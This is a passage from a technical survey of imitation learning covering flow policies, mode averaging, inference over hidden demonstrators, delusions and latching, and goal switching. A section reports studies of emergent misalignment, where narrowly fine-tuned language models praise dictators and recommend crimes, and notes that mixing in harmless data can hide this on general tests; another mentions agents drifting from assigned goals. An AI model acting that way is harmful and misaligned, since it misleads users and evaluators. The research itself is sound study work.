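Diffusion and flow policies don't use clusters. They turn random noise into an action over several small steps. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) gives the training rule for the flow version. It takes a recorded action a and a random number z, and forms a point between them, I = t·a + (1 − t)·z, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network takes I, t and the observation as input, and learns by squared error to predict the direction a − z.

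This is still regression, but the network averages only over the recorded actions that could have led to the point it is given. In the obstacle example, a point at 0.2 has a 69% probability of having come from a right-hand driver halfway through the process (t = 0.5), and a 99.9% probability at t = 0.8. The average direction therefore leads more clearly towards the right-hand group as the process goes on. A positive starting number ends near +1 and a negative one near −1, so the starting noise determines which group of drivers the policy imitates.

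### Diverse human demonstrations

*Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduced D3IL, a benchmark that measures whether policies reproduce this kind of variety. People operated a simulated robot arm in five tasks that each have several solutions. In one task, Avoiding, the arm always starts from the same point and has to pass six obstacles to reach a finish line. There are 24 successful routes, and the dataset has four demonstrations of each.

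The researchers ran each trained policy many times and computed the entropy of its routes, scaled so that 0 means it always takes the same route and 1 means it takes every route equally often. The policies in the results below all use transformers, a type of network that handles sequences, and received object positions instead of images.

| Policy | Success, Avoiding | Entropy, Avoiding | Success, stacking one block |
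|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 83% | 0 | 24% |
| Variational autoencoder | 85% | 0.22 | 31% |
| Behavior Transformer | 75% | 0.84 | 16% |
| Diffusion (DDPM-GPT) | 93% | 0.90 | 90% |
| Diffusion (BESO) | 95% | 0.86 | 91% |

The variational autoencoder, which feeds a random code into the network, could in principle produce many routes but used few. The Behavior Transformer used many routes but was less reliable than regression on several tasks. Only the diffusion policies did well on both variety and reliability, and even they succeeded in at most 12% of attempts to stack three blocks.

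A policy can succeed often while showing little variety in its behavior, as measured by entropy. In a task that required pushing two blocks to target zones, the variational autoencoder had the highest success rate, 95%, but an entropy of only 0.07.

The regression policy's 83% success rate had a standard deviation of 0.41 over six training runs. That is what we would see if five runs always succeeded and one always failed, which makes sense for a policy that does the same thing every time from the same starting point. In that case, five of the six policies had found a way through the obstacles, even though averaging the routes could easily have led them into one.

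### Do several modes matter in practice?

Pan and colleagues argue that the ability to represent several modes does not explain the success of diffusion and flow policies in robotics. They think earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers paired diffusion with large modern networks and regression with small old ones. They compared flow and regression policies with the same networks on 28 common benchmarks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a few tasks, and those required high precision, such as inserting a part.

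They then looked for multiple modes directly. They drew many actions from a flow policy in situations where several choices seemed reasonable, such as when a robot could push a T-shaped block from either side. The samples formed a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which would fail badly in the obstacle example. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% in the block-pushing task, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen, and from 80% to 76% in a tool-hanging task.

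Their third test is less convincing. They collected new demonstrations from a flow policy with its randomness turned off, so the data could no longer contain two different actions for the same situation. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, but the gap was 8 points, down from 20 on the original human demonstrations (78% to 58%). Pan and colleagues call this a slight narrowing and accept that some hidden variety may remain in the human data. The narrowing seems more than slight, although data from a robot policy may also be easier to imitate for other reasons.

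Pan and colleagues also designed a policy that predicts an action by regression, then feeds that prediction back into the network and predicts again. In training, the second step receives the recorded action with some noise mixed in. The policy uses no randomness when it acts, so it can't choose between left and right at random. Yet it roughly matched flow across their tasks, scoring 82.2% against flow's 81.6% on a set of long robot tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from refining an action in supervised steps, with noise during training, which keeps actions plausible in unfamiliar situations.

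They attribute the missing modes to the sparsity of robot datasets. Observations have many dimensions and there are few demonstrations, so two people rarely do different things in nearly the same situation. A regression policy can then go left for one image and right for a slightly different one without averaging the two. This would explain why the regression policy in the driving simulator went right almost every time. It also fits the kitchen task, where Pan and colleagues' regression policies completed subtasks in about as many different orders as their flow policies did.

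D3IL doesn't establish whether diffusion's large lead in stacking blocks comes from representing several modes or from handling a task that requires precision. It does show that regression can't produce different behaviors from an identical starting point, even when it succeeds at the task.

Pan and colleagues accept that regression averages the actions when the data contain several for one situation, and they leave open how often this happens when a policy learns many tasks. Pooled recordings of many people seem more likely to contain such conflicts than a few hundred demonstrations of one task, because the more players a dataset has, the more often two of them will see nearly the same view and want different things. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about typical robot benchmarks but weaker evidence about web video.

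### Who vanishes under mode seeking

Ke and colleagues argue that imitating one mode is enough in many tasks. A policy that always goes right around the tree doesn't reproduce the half of drivers who go left, but this failure is predictable and doesn't cause a crash. That is a good tradeoff if the aim is to get past the tree.

When a policy imitates only one group, how well it represents the people in the data depends on that group's size. If the group's actions don't overlap with anyone else's, a policy that reproduces them has a reverse KL of −ln w, where w is the group's mixture weight. In the Minecraft example, the reverse KL is 0.29 for imitating only the builders, who supply 75% of the data, and 1.39 for imitating only the miners. The minimum is therefore at the builders, and the policy doesn't imitate the miners at all. In practice, training may stop at a smaller group if the policy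 started out close to it, as Ke and colleagues note.

This calculation doesn't take skill into account. If novices supply 90% of the recordings and play differently from experts, the loss is 0.11 for imitating only the novices and 2.30 for imitating only the experts, so a mode-seeking policy would leave out the experts' way of playing.

The calculation changes if training applies reverse KL separately in each state. Experts account for 85% of the weight at the diamond stage in the earlier example, so there the cheapest choice is to imitate them, while near the start of the game it is to imitate novices. The result is a policy that plays like a novice until it reaches the diamonds and like an expert afterwards, which matches nobody in the data. (Lowering the sampling temperature can also remove the less common modes, without any retraining.)

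Averaging also loses a person's behavior only where it differs from the majority's. If a miner walks, eats and fights like everyone else, the miner still contributes to those parts of the policy, and the policy loses only the decision to dig. This loss can be serious for a behavior prior, because later training improves the policy by trying actions and reinforcing those that work. If the prior doesn't dig, the policy will rarely try digging and learn that it is useful.

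## How a policy with memory infers whom it is imitating

An ideal imitator with full history acts like a single demonstrator within each episode because each action changes its posterior over demonstrators, which determines its next action. In small examples, this happens quickly.

Suppose two players supply equal shares of the data and repeatedly face the same choice. The first chops wood 90% of the time and digs stone 10% of the time, and the second does the opposite. The imitator opens with a chop half the time. After one chop, the imitated player is nine times as likely to be the first as the second, so the probability of another chop is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two chops, the odds are 81 to 1 in favor of the first player, and the probability of a third chop is 89%. It can't rise above 90%, because the first player chops only 90% of the time.

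Each chop multiplies the odds by nine and each dig divides them by nine, so their total change depends only on the number of chops minus the number of digs. One chop followed by one dig leaves the odds unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies to skill. Suppose half the data comes from experts, who blunder on 2% of their moves, and half from novices, who blunder on 20%. The imitator's chance of blundering on the first move is 11%. One blunder makes "novice" ten times as probable as "expert", which puts the probability of "novice" at 91% and raises the chance of a blunder on the next move to 18%. A sound move is much weaker evidence, since novices make those 80% of the time. It multiplies the odds of "expert" by only 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so it takes twelve sound moves in a row to outweigh one blunder.

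This is not a fault in an ideal imitator, which blunders as often as the demonstrators do overall, and more in some episodes because some people blunder more. But a real network also makes mistakes of its own, and the posterior updates on them as if a demonstrator had made them. In this example, the evidence favors "novice" in the long run once more than about 8% of moves are blunders. An imitator that starts out playing like an expert but adds seven blunders per hundred moves through its own imprecision will tend to drift into playing like a novice, and will then make a novice's blunders in addition to its own.

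### Skill in a chess-playing network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for this kind of inference in networks that predict chess games. The networks learned from 16 million games on the public site Lichess, reading each record one character at a time and predicting the next character. They saw the moves but not the players' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from results against rated opponents. (Some later chess models do receive the rating as an input.)

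Karvonen then trained linear probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. Between turns 25 and 35, a probe estimated the white player's rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap looks modest because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range is already fairly accurate.

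Karvonen therefore also used the probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the larger trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one. Accuracy peaked at the final layer, whereas information about piece positions peaked earlier. Karvonen guesses that the network computes a range of plausible moves and a skill estimate in parallel, and that the estimate then affects which move it outputs.

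Finding information about skill with a probe doesn't establish that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 high-skill games, subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games, and added or subtracted the resulting "skill vector" while the network played. The opponent was the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest level, roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began from the standard starting position and others after 20 random moves.

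| Network and start | Unmodified | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The figures are win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. The drops on the right are weaker evidence than the gains after a random start, because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse, though Karvonen did check that over 98% of its moves stayed legal. The gains are harder to explain without an estimate of skill. Twenty random moves look like the play of very weak players, and a network that predicts how such players continue will play badly too, even if it is able to play better. The Elo probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which fits this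 explanation, but random moves are unlike anything the probe saw in training. The larger network also still won far less often after a random start than from a normal one, so the unfamiliar positions probably hurt its play too.

This is the earlier blunder example in a real network. The mistakes came from outside, but the network continued as though the player had made them.

### Authors of text

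A language model trained on web text is also a cloned policy, with words as its actions and millions of authors as demonstrators. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that such a model can infer properties of the author from the text so far, and that these inferences shape what it writes next.

Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Type A authors write statements from one list of beliefs, type B authors from another, and type O authors from both, even where the lists contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, without labeling the authors. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. The collection as a whole was incoherent, but most articles had a consistent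 point of view.

A linear model identified the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token 98% of the time. That is close to the best possible result if each statement is one token and the two lists are equally long and don't overlap. In that case, one time in sixteen, an O author's first five statements all come from one list and look just like an A or B author's. Even a perfect calculation would therefore be right only about 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average activations of A articles, 89% of what it generated was of type A.

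Evidence from larger models is patchier. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the text the network generated. Andreas also cites a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A large model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Andreas stresses that these results cover only small parts of an author's beliefs and goals, and that models often contradict themselves within a single document.

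*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives the same weighted sum as the full-history formula, with a hidden speaker in place of the demonstrator. The paper compares pretrained models with versions of the same models after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model had to continue real conversations as one of the people in them.

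Human replies were about as predictable to the pretrained models as the models' own replies, as we should expect if both come from the same distribution. On three collections of conversations, the pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on a measure that compares the overall distributions of generated and human replies, where 1 means indistinguishable. For the instruction-tuned models, their own replies were very predictable and human replies much less so. Kang and colleagues think this is because instruction tuning aims for a single consistent voice, so the context no longer has much effect on who seems to be speaking.

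Neither measure isolates the inference, though, because a model that ignored who was speaking but matched people in general could do well on both. Kang and colleagues also warn that pretrained models can lose track of a speaker's goals and state of mind over long conversations, which the ideal imitator would never do. They add that if a prompt gives a few traits, a model makes no error by inventing different further traits in two runs, because many people fit the description.

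### Does narrow fine-tuning change the inferred author?

In all of these cases, the evidence about the demonstrator is in the context, and the network's weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights and might therefore change the mixture the model draws from. Researchers have debated whether such a change in the mixture explains a finding that Betley and colleagues published in 2025.

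Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. This behavior, which they called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an account of this effect.

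The control suggests that the model learned something about the author's intentions as well as about code. On what Nadaf calls the inference account, the training data is evidence about who is writing. Someone who quietly writes insecure code is probably malicious in other ways, so the shift affects every topic. On the rival accumulation account, training pushes the weights in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of these directions also affect unrelated behavior.

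Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same responses twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The difference in activations between the two readings gave a small set of directions that four unrelated topics largely shared. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

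This is good evidence that the model represented kinds of speaker before the fine-tuning and that the fine-tuning used those representations. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach. And in Nadaf's runs, the models trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%) as those trained on plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). The contrast that motivated the inference account therefore did not appear in the answers at this scale.

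Other results are mixed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features in four models that switch misalignment on or off. Strengthening one of them, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The inference account can accommodate this difference, because a story about a villain is evidence about a storyteller, whereas a harmful answer to a user is evidence about the assistant.

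In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six narrow datasets and then asked it whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, it chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs. After training on insecure code, security advice or legal advice, it always chose the aligned one, although it still gave harmful answers to most questions within ten tries. If fine-tuning had simply replaced one author with another, the model's self-description and behavior should have changed together.

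*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different people. Models answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, one model gave the most extreme rating available in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so part of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself.

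Context still matters after fine-tuning. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment on general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. A mixture of authors would behave this way if the malicious author kept a small weight overall but a large one on those familiar prompts. Together, these studies make it likely that fine-tuning acts on representations of character, but they don't establish that it works like a simple update about a single author.

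### Tastes and facts

The posterior depends on the actions in the history, which are the policy's own when it is acting. Whether they should count as evidence depends on what the hidden variable is.

If the hidden variable is the player's own taste, it is harmless for an imitator to count its past actions as evidence. An imitator that chops wood at random and then infers that it prefers wood will keep chopping, and so behave like one consistent person. The inference comes true because nothing else in the game depends on that preference.

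A policy with memory can draw false conclusions from its own actions when it imitates people who knew things it doesn't. If the recorded players knew from earlier sessions where the ore lay and dug straight towards it, an imitator without that knowledge must pick a direction at random. In the recordings, players who dug north had ore to the north, so once the imitator digs north, it infers that there is ore to the north, which may be false.

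*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusion. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows the contents always opens the box with the prize, so every opened box in the data contains a prize. An imitator that can't see the contents picks a box at random, then predicts a prize with certainty and is wrong half the time.

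The error comes from one factor in the update. Write k for what the demonstrator knew, a for the action and o for what happened next. Prediction from recordings uses

P(k | a, o) ∝ P(k) P(a | k) P(o | k, a)

The middle factor is the expert's probability of taking that action given the knowledge. It is informative when the expert acted, but the imitator chose its action without knowing k, so the correct calculation leaves the factor out:

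P(k | do(a), o) ∝ P(k) P(o | k, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the imitator imposed it rather than observed it. The imitator can then learn only from the action's effects.

Leaving the factor out is a mistake when the hidden variable is a taste. Wood and stone respond in the same way whoever is playing, so the outcomes give no evidence about who prefers what, and the posterior would never move from its starting value. The imitator would in effect draw a new player at each step, which is per-step switching. Ortega and colleagues address this case, remarking that the ordinary update is right if the action comes first in the causal order and determines the hidden variable.

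A player's skill falls somewhere between the two. It doesn't change the position on the board, but a network can't gain expert skill just by inferring that it is imitating an expert. Karvonen's results with random openings suggest that it can play below its ability after inferring that it is imitating a novice.

### Latching

Over many steps, a delusion can become a habit that persists despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, where the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

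Suppose the imitator pulls a lever and gets nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so when the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that the lever is best by six. The failure divides those odds by three, so overall they double. After three failures in a row on the same lever, the imitator's posterior that the lever is best has risen from 20% to 67%. The correct posterior, which counts only the failures as evidence, is 0.9%.

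Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the imitator counted its own pulls as evidence, it found the best lever in one run. In another it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and got five payouts, and in the third it pulled a different wrong lever 14 times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers early on and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs. Three runs are a small sample, but the difference follows from the arithmetic of the two methods.

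Swamy and colleagues use the term latching for a policy's tendency to repeat its own past actions. They note that engineers had already seen it in self-driving cars that kept steering, braking or accelerating because they had just done so. They simulated the lever game over 2,000 steps for many combinations of expert error and feedback error. Cloning either matched the expert or failed badly, and a slight change in one setting could switch the outcome. When it failed, it typically picked a lever at random and stuck with it, so its choice was right one time in five.

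A wrong guess can sustain itself as long as the expert's choice is stronger evidence than a single piece of feedback, so the tipping point should lie where the two are equally strong. In Ortega and colleagues' game, the choice changes the odds by a factor of six and the feedback by a factor of three, so the guess survives. It would stop surviving if the feedback were right more than six times in seven, or about 86% of the time. This also explains why Swamy and colleagues found that cloning works over a wider range of feedback quality when the expert is clumsier, because the choices of an expert who is often wrong are weaker evidence.

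### Training on the policy's own play

Swamy and colleagues' remedy is on-policy training, in which the learner plays and the expert corrects the learner's actions, as in DAgger. Because the learner chose those actions without knowing the hidden fact, they don't predict the expert's corrections across many episodes, but the feedback does. Training therefore teaches the network to ignore its earlier choices and attend to their results. In the lever game, on-policy learning matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

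They also tested simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew a target speed, and the learner saw only whether it was running faster or slower than the target. In another, the learner found out the target only after 200 steps. Cloning did worse when it could see the last five steps than when it saw only the current one, because it could repeat the past actions it saw. DAgger's performance didn't drop comparably, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. Swamy and colleagues prove a matching result for long episodes. An on-policy learner's average shortfall depends on the errors it still makes late in the episode, while a cloned policy's early errors may continue to hurt its performance. The guarantee requires that the learner can recover from early mistakes, as it can after pulling the wrong lever but not after falling into a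 ravine.

On-policy training needs an expert to ask or an environment to practice in, and a video archive provides neither. As Ortega and colleagues explain, once the learner picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Adding more recordings doesn't solve this, because another recording that starts with the learner's action may come from a player who knew something else.

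Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work from recordings alone, which requires further assumptions. They separate what the expert knew from noise that neither the expert nor the learner could see. In their example, an airline's staff set ticket prices with knowledge of the season, while fluctuating costs also move the final price. If the noise adds to the action and fades after a known number of steps, older parts of the history can help separate the expert's decisions from the noise. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods in their simulations, but the assumption that noise adds to the action suits a price or a steering angle better than a key press.

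Ortega and colleagues expect delusions to matter little when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as when ore is visible on the screen. The risk is greater in long video series, where a player forty episodes in can walk confidently towards a village that was last on screen an hour earlier.

On-policy correction also has a drawback when a crowd supplies the corrections. Suppose a randomly chosen builder or miner labels each of the learner's episodes with what they would do. The learner's earlier actions are then unrelated to who is labeling, so it learns to ignore them and goes back to switching between building and mining from step to step. To avoid this, the labelers would have to continue the plan they see the learner pursuing instead of their own.

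## Goal switching when people pursue conflicting aims

The ideal imitator keeps to one aim because it remembers its earlier actions. Real policies can use only a limited stretch of recent input, called the context window. If the evidence for an aim has left the window and the current screen doesn't show the aim, the policy acts like the memoryless imitator and may switch to a different aim.

The VPT policy processes video in blocks of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. It also carries over some internal activations from earlier blocks. If each of its four attention layers keeps one block's worth, the policy can use information from about half a minute back. Baker and colleagues found that proficient players need a median of 2.3 minutes to make stone tools and more than 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, so the policy can lose access to the start of a plan long before the plan is complete.

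Suppose the policy starts as a builder and loses all trace of its aim ten times during a game, for instance whenever it walks out of sight of the house to fetch sand. If it picks an aim again each time, with a 75% chance of building and a 25% chance of mining, it remains a builder throughout in only 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of games.

### Three causes, and how to tell them apart

A policy can appear to change its aim because of lost memory, or because the players it imitates change their plans. Someone building a house may notice a cave and go exploring, and a faithful imitator will do so as often as people do.

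People with different aims can also act alike at first. Many players who intend to mine begin by chopping wood, because they need a pickaxe. Chopping wood is therefore consistent with both mining and building, and even a policy with perfect memory would sometimes start to dig after chopping. An observer who had taken the policy for a builder may mistake this for a switch in goals.

One way to separate these causes is to measure how surprising the first action of the new activity was. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to human play in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*. They run a version of VPT over long Minecraft recordings and mark a boundary wherever the model's loss on the player's next action rises far above its running average.

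The method works because people seldom change activity, so a model that has identified the current activity assigns little probability to the first move of another. Suppose players switch once in a thousand actions, and the first move of the new activity has a probability of 0.1% under the old activity and 50% under the new one. The model then assigns that move a probability of about 0.15%, which gives a loss of 6.5, compared with 0.69 for a routine action with a probability of 50%.

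An observer could extend this test to a policy's own play by scoring each action with both the policy and a second model trained on the same recordings with a longer memory. The results should differ.

| Cause | Probability under the policy | Probability under the longer-memory model | How often people do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost memory | Ordinary | Very low | Less often |
| Imitated change of plan | Very low | Very low | About as often |
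| Aims that looked alike | Ordinary | Ordinary | About as often |

A policy that no longer has its earlier plan in memory doesn't treat the new activity as unlikely, so its own loss can't reveal the switch. Comparing the policy with people requires recordings of players in similar situations, and the test depends on a good model with a longer memory.

Another approach is to infer the aim directly from behavior. *Agents and Devices* (2018) does this in a small grid with four possible goals. It predicts how an agent pursuing each goal would move and compares the predictions with the agent's path, allowing the goal to change at time t with probability 1/(t + 1). That assumption suits short paths, but over an hour of Minecraft, or 72,000 actions, it implies about eleven switches, half of them in the first 17 seconds. Inferring goals from gameplay would require a different assumption, such as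 a constant switching rate estimated from human recordings.

### What researchers have measured

No published work appears to measure how often a video-trained agent changes its aim midway. The nearest evidence from Minecraft is a remark in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), which uses 500 episodes in which VPT models collected two blocks of stone and describes the play as noisy, with redundant actions and wandering. The wandering could come from any of the three causes, or from clumsiness.

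*Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) reports an experiment in which three robot policies each received a demonstration of the task to perform. All the simulated scenes began with identical images. Each attempt ran for 300 steps, even after a success, and the researchers recorded whether the robot achieved any of the ten possible goals. When the demonstration showed a task absent from training, the policies completed a task from training instead in 27, 5 and 87 of their 180 attempts each. One policy put a bowl on the stove after a demonstration of putting it on a plate.

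These robots may have pursued the wrong goal from the start, in which case the counts measure how often they substituted one goal for another, not how often they switched partway through. The same design would still work for a game agent. Researchers could start many games from one saved world, let each run for an hour and record every activity, including those the policy abandons.

Other experiments impose the switch. *DeRail* (2026) changes a robot's instruction while it is carrying out the previous one. If the policy keeps context from earlier actions, *DeRail* clears that context when the instruction changes, so that the old instruction no longer affects the policy through its memory. Memory that helps a policy keep to a plan can therefore make it harder for the policy to drop that plan on request.

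*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests language-model agents on a task where they must minimize emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then return to maximizing profit without a reminder. Most drifted from the active goal at times in both phases. These agents were given written goals, whereas a policy cloned from video has to infer its aim from the recorded play.

### VPT's caption experiment

One way to keep an aim in the policy's context window is to supply it at every step. Baker and colleagues tried this with players' speech. About 17,000 hours of their web video had closed captions, and players sometimes announce a plan, such as chopping trees to make an axe.

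The team split the videos into 30-second chunks and gave every frame in a chunk the same text, made up of the chunk's captions plus the line before and the line after. About 95% of the captions had no punctuation or capital letters, so the team used a program to restore the punctuation. A language model then turned each text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small new network converted these into a signal that it added to the policy's internal activations at every frame. The team fine-tuned a VPT policy with 220 million parameters on the captioned videos for four passes through the data.

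Because the text for a chunk covers the full 30 seconds, the first frame is paired with words the player had not yet spoken. These words give the policy information about the player's upcoming actions that it could not get from the picture.

To test the result, the researchers gave the policy one of seven sentences and ran 1,000 five-minute games with each. Each sentence began "I'm going to" and named an activity: exploring, finding water, collecting seeds, chopping wood, collecting dirt, digging as far as possible or making a house. The researchers measured the distance traveled and the items collected.

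Text instructions steered the policy successfully in four ways. It went significantly farther from its starting point when told to explore or find water, and it collected more seeds, oak logs or dirt when told to collect them. It also collected a lot of dirt when told to dig. As a side effect, it traveled farther when looking for seeds, probably because the grass that yields them doesn't grow everywhere.

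Other instructions failed. The researchers couldn't get the policy to gather flowers or hunt animals, though the untuned policy sometimes did both. They watched videos of games with the house instruction and weren't convinced that the policy was any closer to building one. In a separate test, the policy started with an open crafting window, a set of materials, and a sentence naming an item to make. The sentence had no significant effect on what the policy made. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, which is weaker, it often made the stone one.

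Baker and colleagues think that the policy was following players' usual habits regardless of the instruction. People tend to make tools in the same order, so the materials at hand already predict the next item well. Such habits can override an instruction. If 99% of players with those materials make the stone pickaxe, and the instruction's wording is ten times as likely to appear when players make the wooden one, the instruction raises the probability of the wooden pickaxe only from 1% to 9%. Captions are probably weak evidence in many cases, since players also joke, tell stories and describe what they have just done.

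The experiment did not test whether the sentences prevented switching. A policy that collected twice as many seeds might have done so in one long stretch or by returning to them repeatedly between other activities. The researchers judged the steering too weak to be useful in practice.

In Video PreTraining, fine-tuning a Minecraft policy had a much stronger effect when the people recorded shared one aim. Contractors recorded about 420 hours of video in which they started in new worlds and had ten minutes to build a basic house. After fine-tuning on these recordings, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables, compared with 2.5 times as many after fine-tuning on web videos of players starting new games. The shared aim may explain much of this difference, but the contractors' videos also came from the same game engine as the tests, which could have contributed.

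### Committing to several actions at once

A policy can also switch goals less often by making fewer decisions. In action chunking, it predicts a sequence of actions and carries out some or all of them before observing again. In the wood-and-stone game, drawing five actions at a time would raise the memoryless policy's chance of making the tool from 10.9% to 50%.

*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the benefits and drawbacks of predicting actions in chunks. In the paper's model, a demonstrator's actions depend on the visible state and on hidden factors that persist over time, such as a subgoal or whether the person is left-handed. The later actions in a chunk depend on the earlier ones, so they continue to reflect the same hidden factors even if the policy has almost no memory. But the policy can't use new observations during the chunk.

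The best length for an action chunk, the sequence of actions a policy commits to before observing again, provably depends on the environment. If the world is deterministic and the policy has learned its workings accurately, longer chunks match the demonstrators better when past strategies vary. If events are hard to predict and older information matters little, shorter chunks do better. For example, a robot that has to catch a moving trolley reacts too late with long chunks, and with short ones it jitters between the styles of left-handed and right-handed demonstrators.

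Bidirectional Decoding is designed to provide both benefits. At every time step, the policy samples many chunks. The algorithm favors chunks close to the one it chose a step earlier, and chunks that resemble samples from a well-trained policy more than samples from a weaker one. Liu and colleagues tested it with two existing types of policy on seven simulated benchmarks and two real tasks, and report a relative improvement of more than 32%.

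This method passes a plan from one chunk to the next only if the actions in the chunk express the plan. If a robot is reaching with its left hand, the next chunk can continue with that hand. But when a Minecraft player crosses a field, the chunk contains only walking, which is the same for builders and miners. Chunks are also short compared with the time a player spends on one aim. Minecraft runs at twenty actions a second, so even fifty actions last only 2.5 seconds.

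### Remembering selected moments

Giving a policy a longer memory to reduce goal switching can make it perform worse. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied robot tasks that require memory, such as searching six drawers for a key or putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then pressing a button. Several people with different strategies and levels of expertise recorded the demonstrations.

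Policies that saw only the current image opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly, or pressed the button after one handful of marshmallows. Policies that also saw a fixed series of past images failed in other ways, sometimes going through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the robot soon has a history unlike any in its training data. In a simulated task of typing a password, they tried to help by training the network to report how many buttons it had pressed. It became more accurate on new human demonstrations, but its accuracy on its own attempts fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate dropped from 56% to 19%. (The latching of cloned policies onto their own past actions is a related problem.)

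The Big Picture Policies (BPP) method gives the policy the current image and only a few past images. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, checks about once a second for an event that matters to the task, such as an open drawer whose inside is visible. The policy keeps the image from the start of each event. Two attempts that differ only in how often the robot fumbled therefore have much the same history.

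| Task | BPP | Past-action prediction | Series of past images | Current image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Mug replacement | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Stacking puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

Past-action prediction, an earlier method, gives the policy the full series of images and also trains it to predict its own past actions. Predicting long chunks of actions during training also helped, even when the robot carried out only the first part of each chunk.

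These results concern a robot that loses track of its progress, not one that changes its aim, though the same remedy could apply to both. The remedy would be harder to use in an open-ended game, because researchers must specify in advance which events matter, and that depends on what the player is trying to do. On the mug task, a policy given the ordinary series of images matched BPP once it had enough demonstrations. Tens of thousands of hours of web video might therefore reduce the problem, although the histories in such video also vary far more.

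### Taking the goal from the recording's own future

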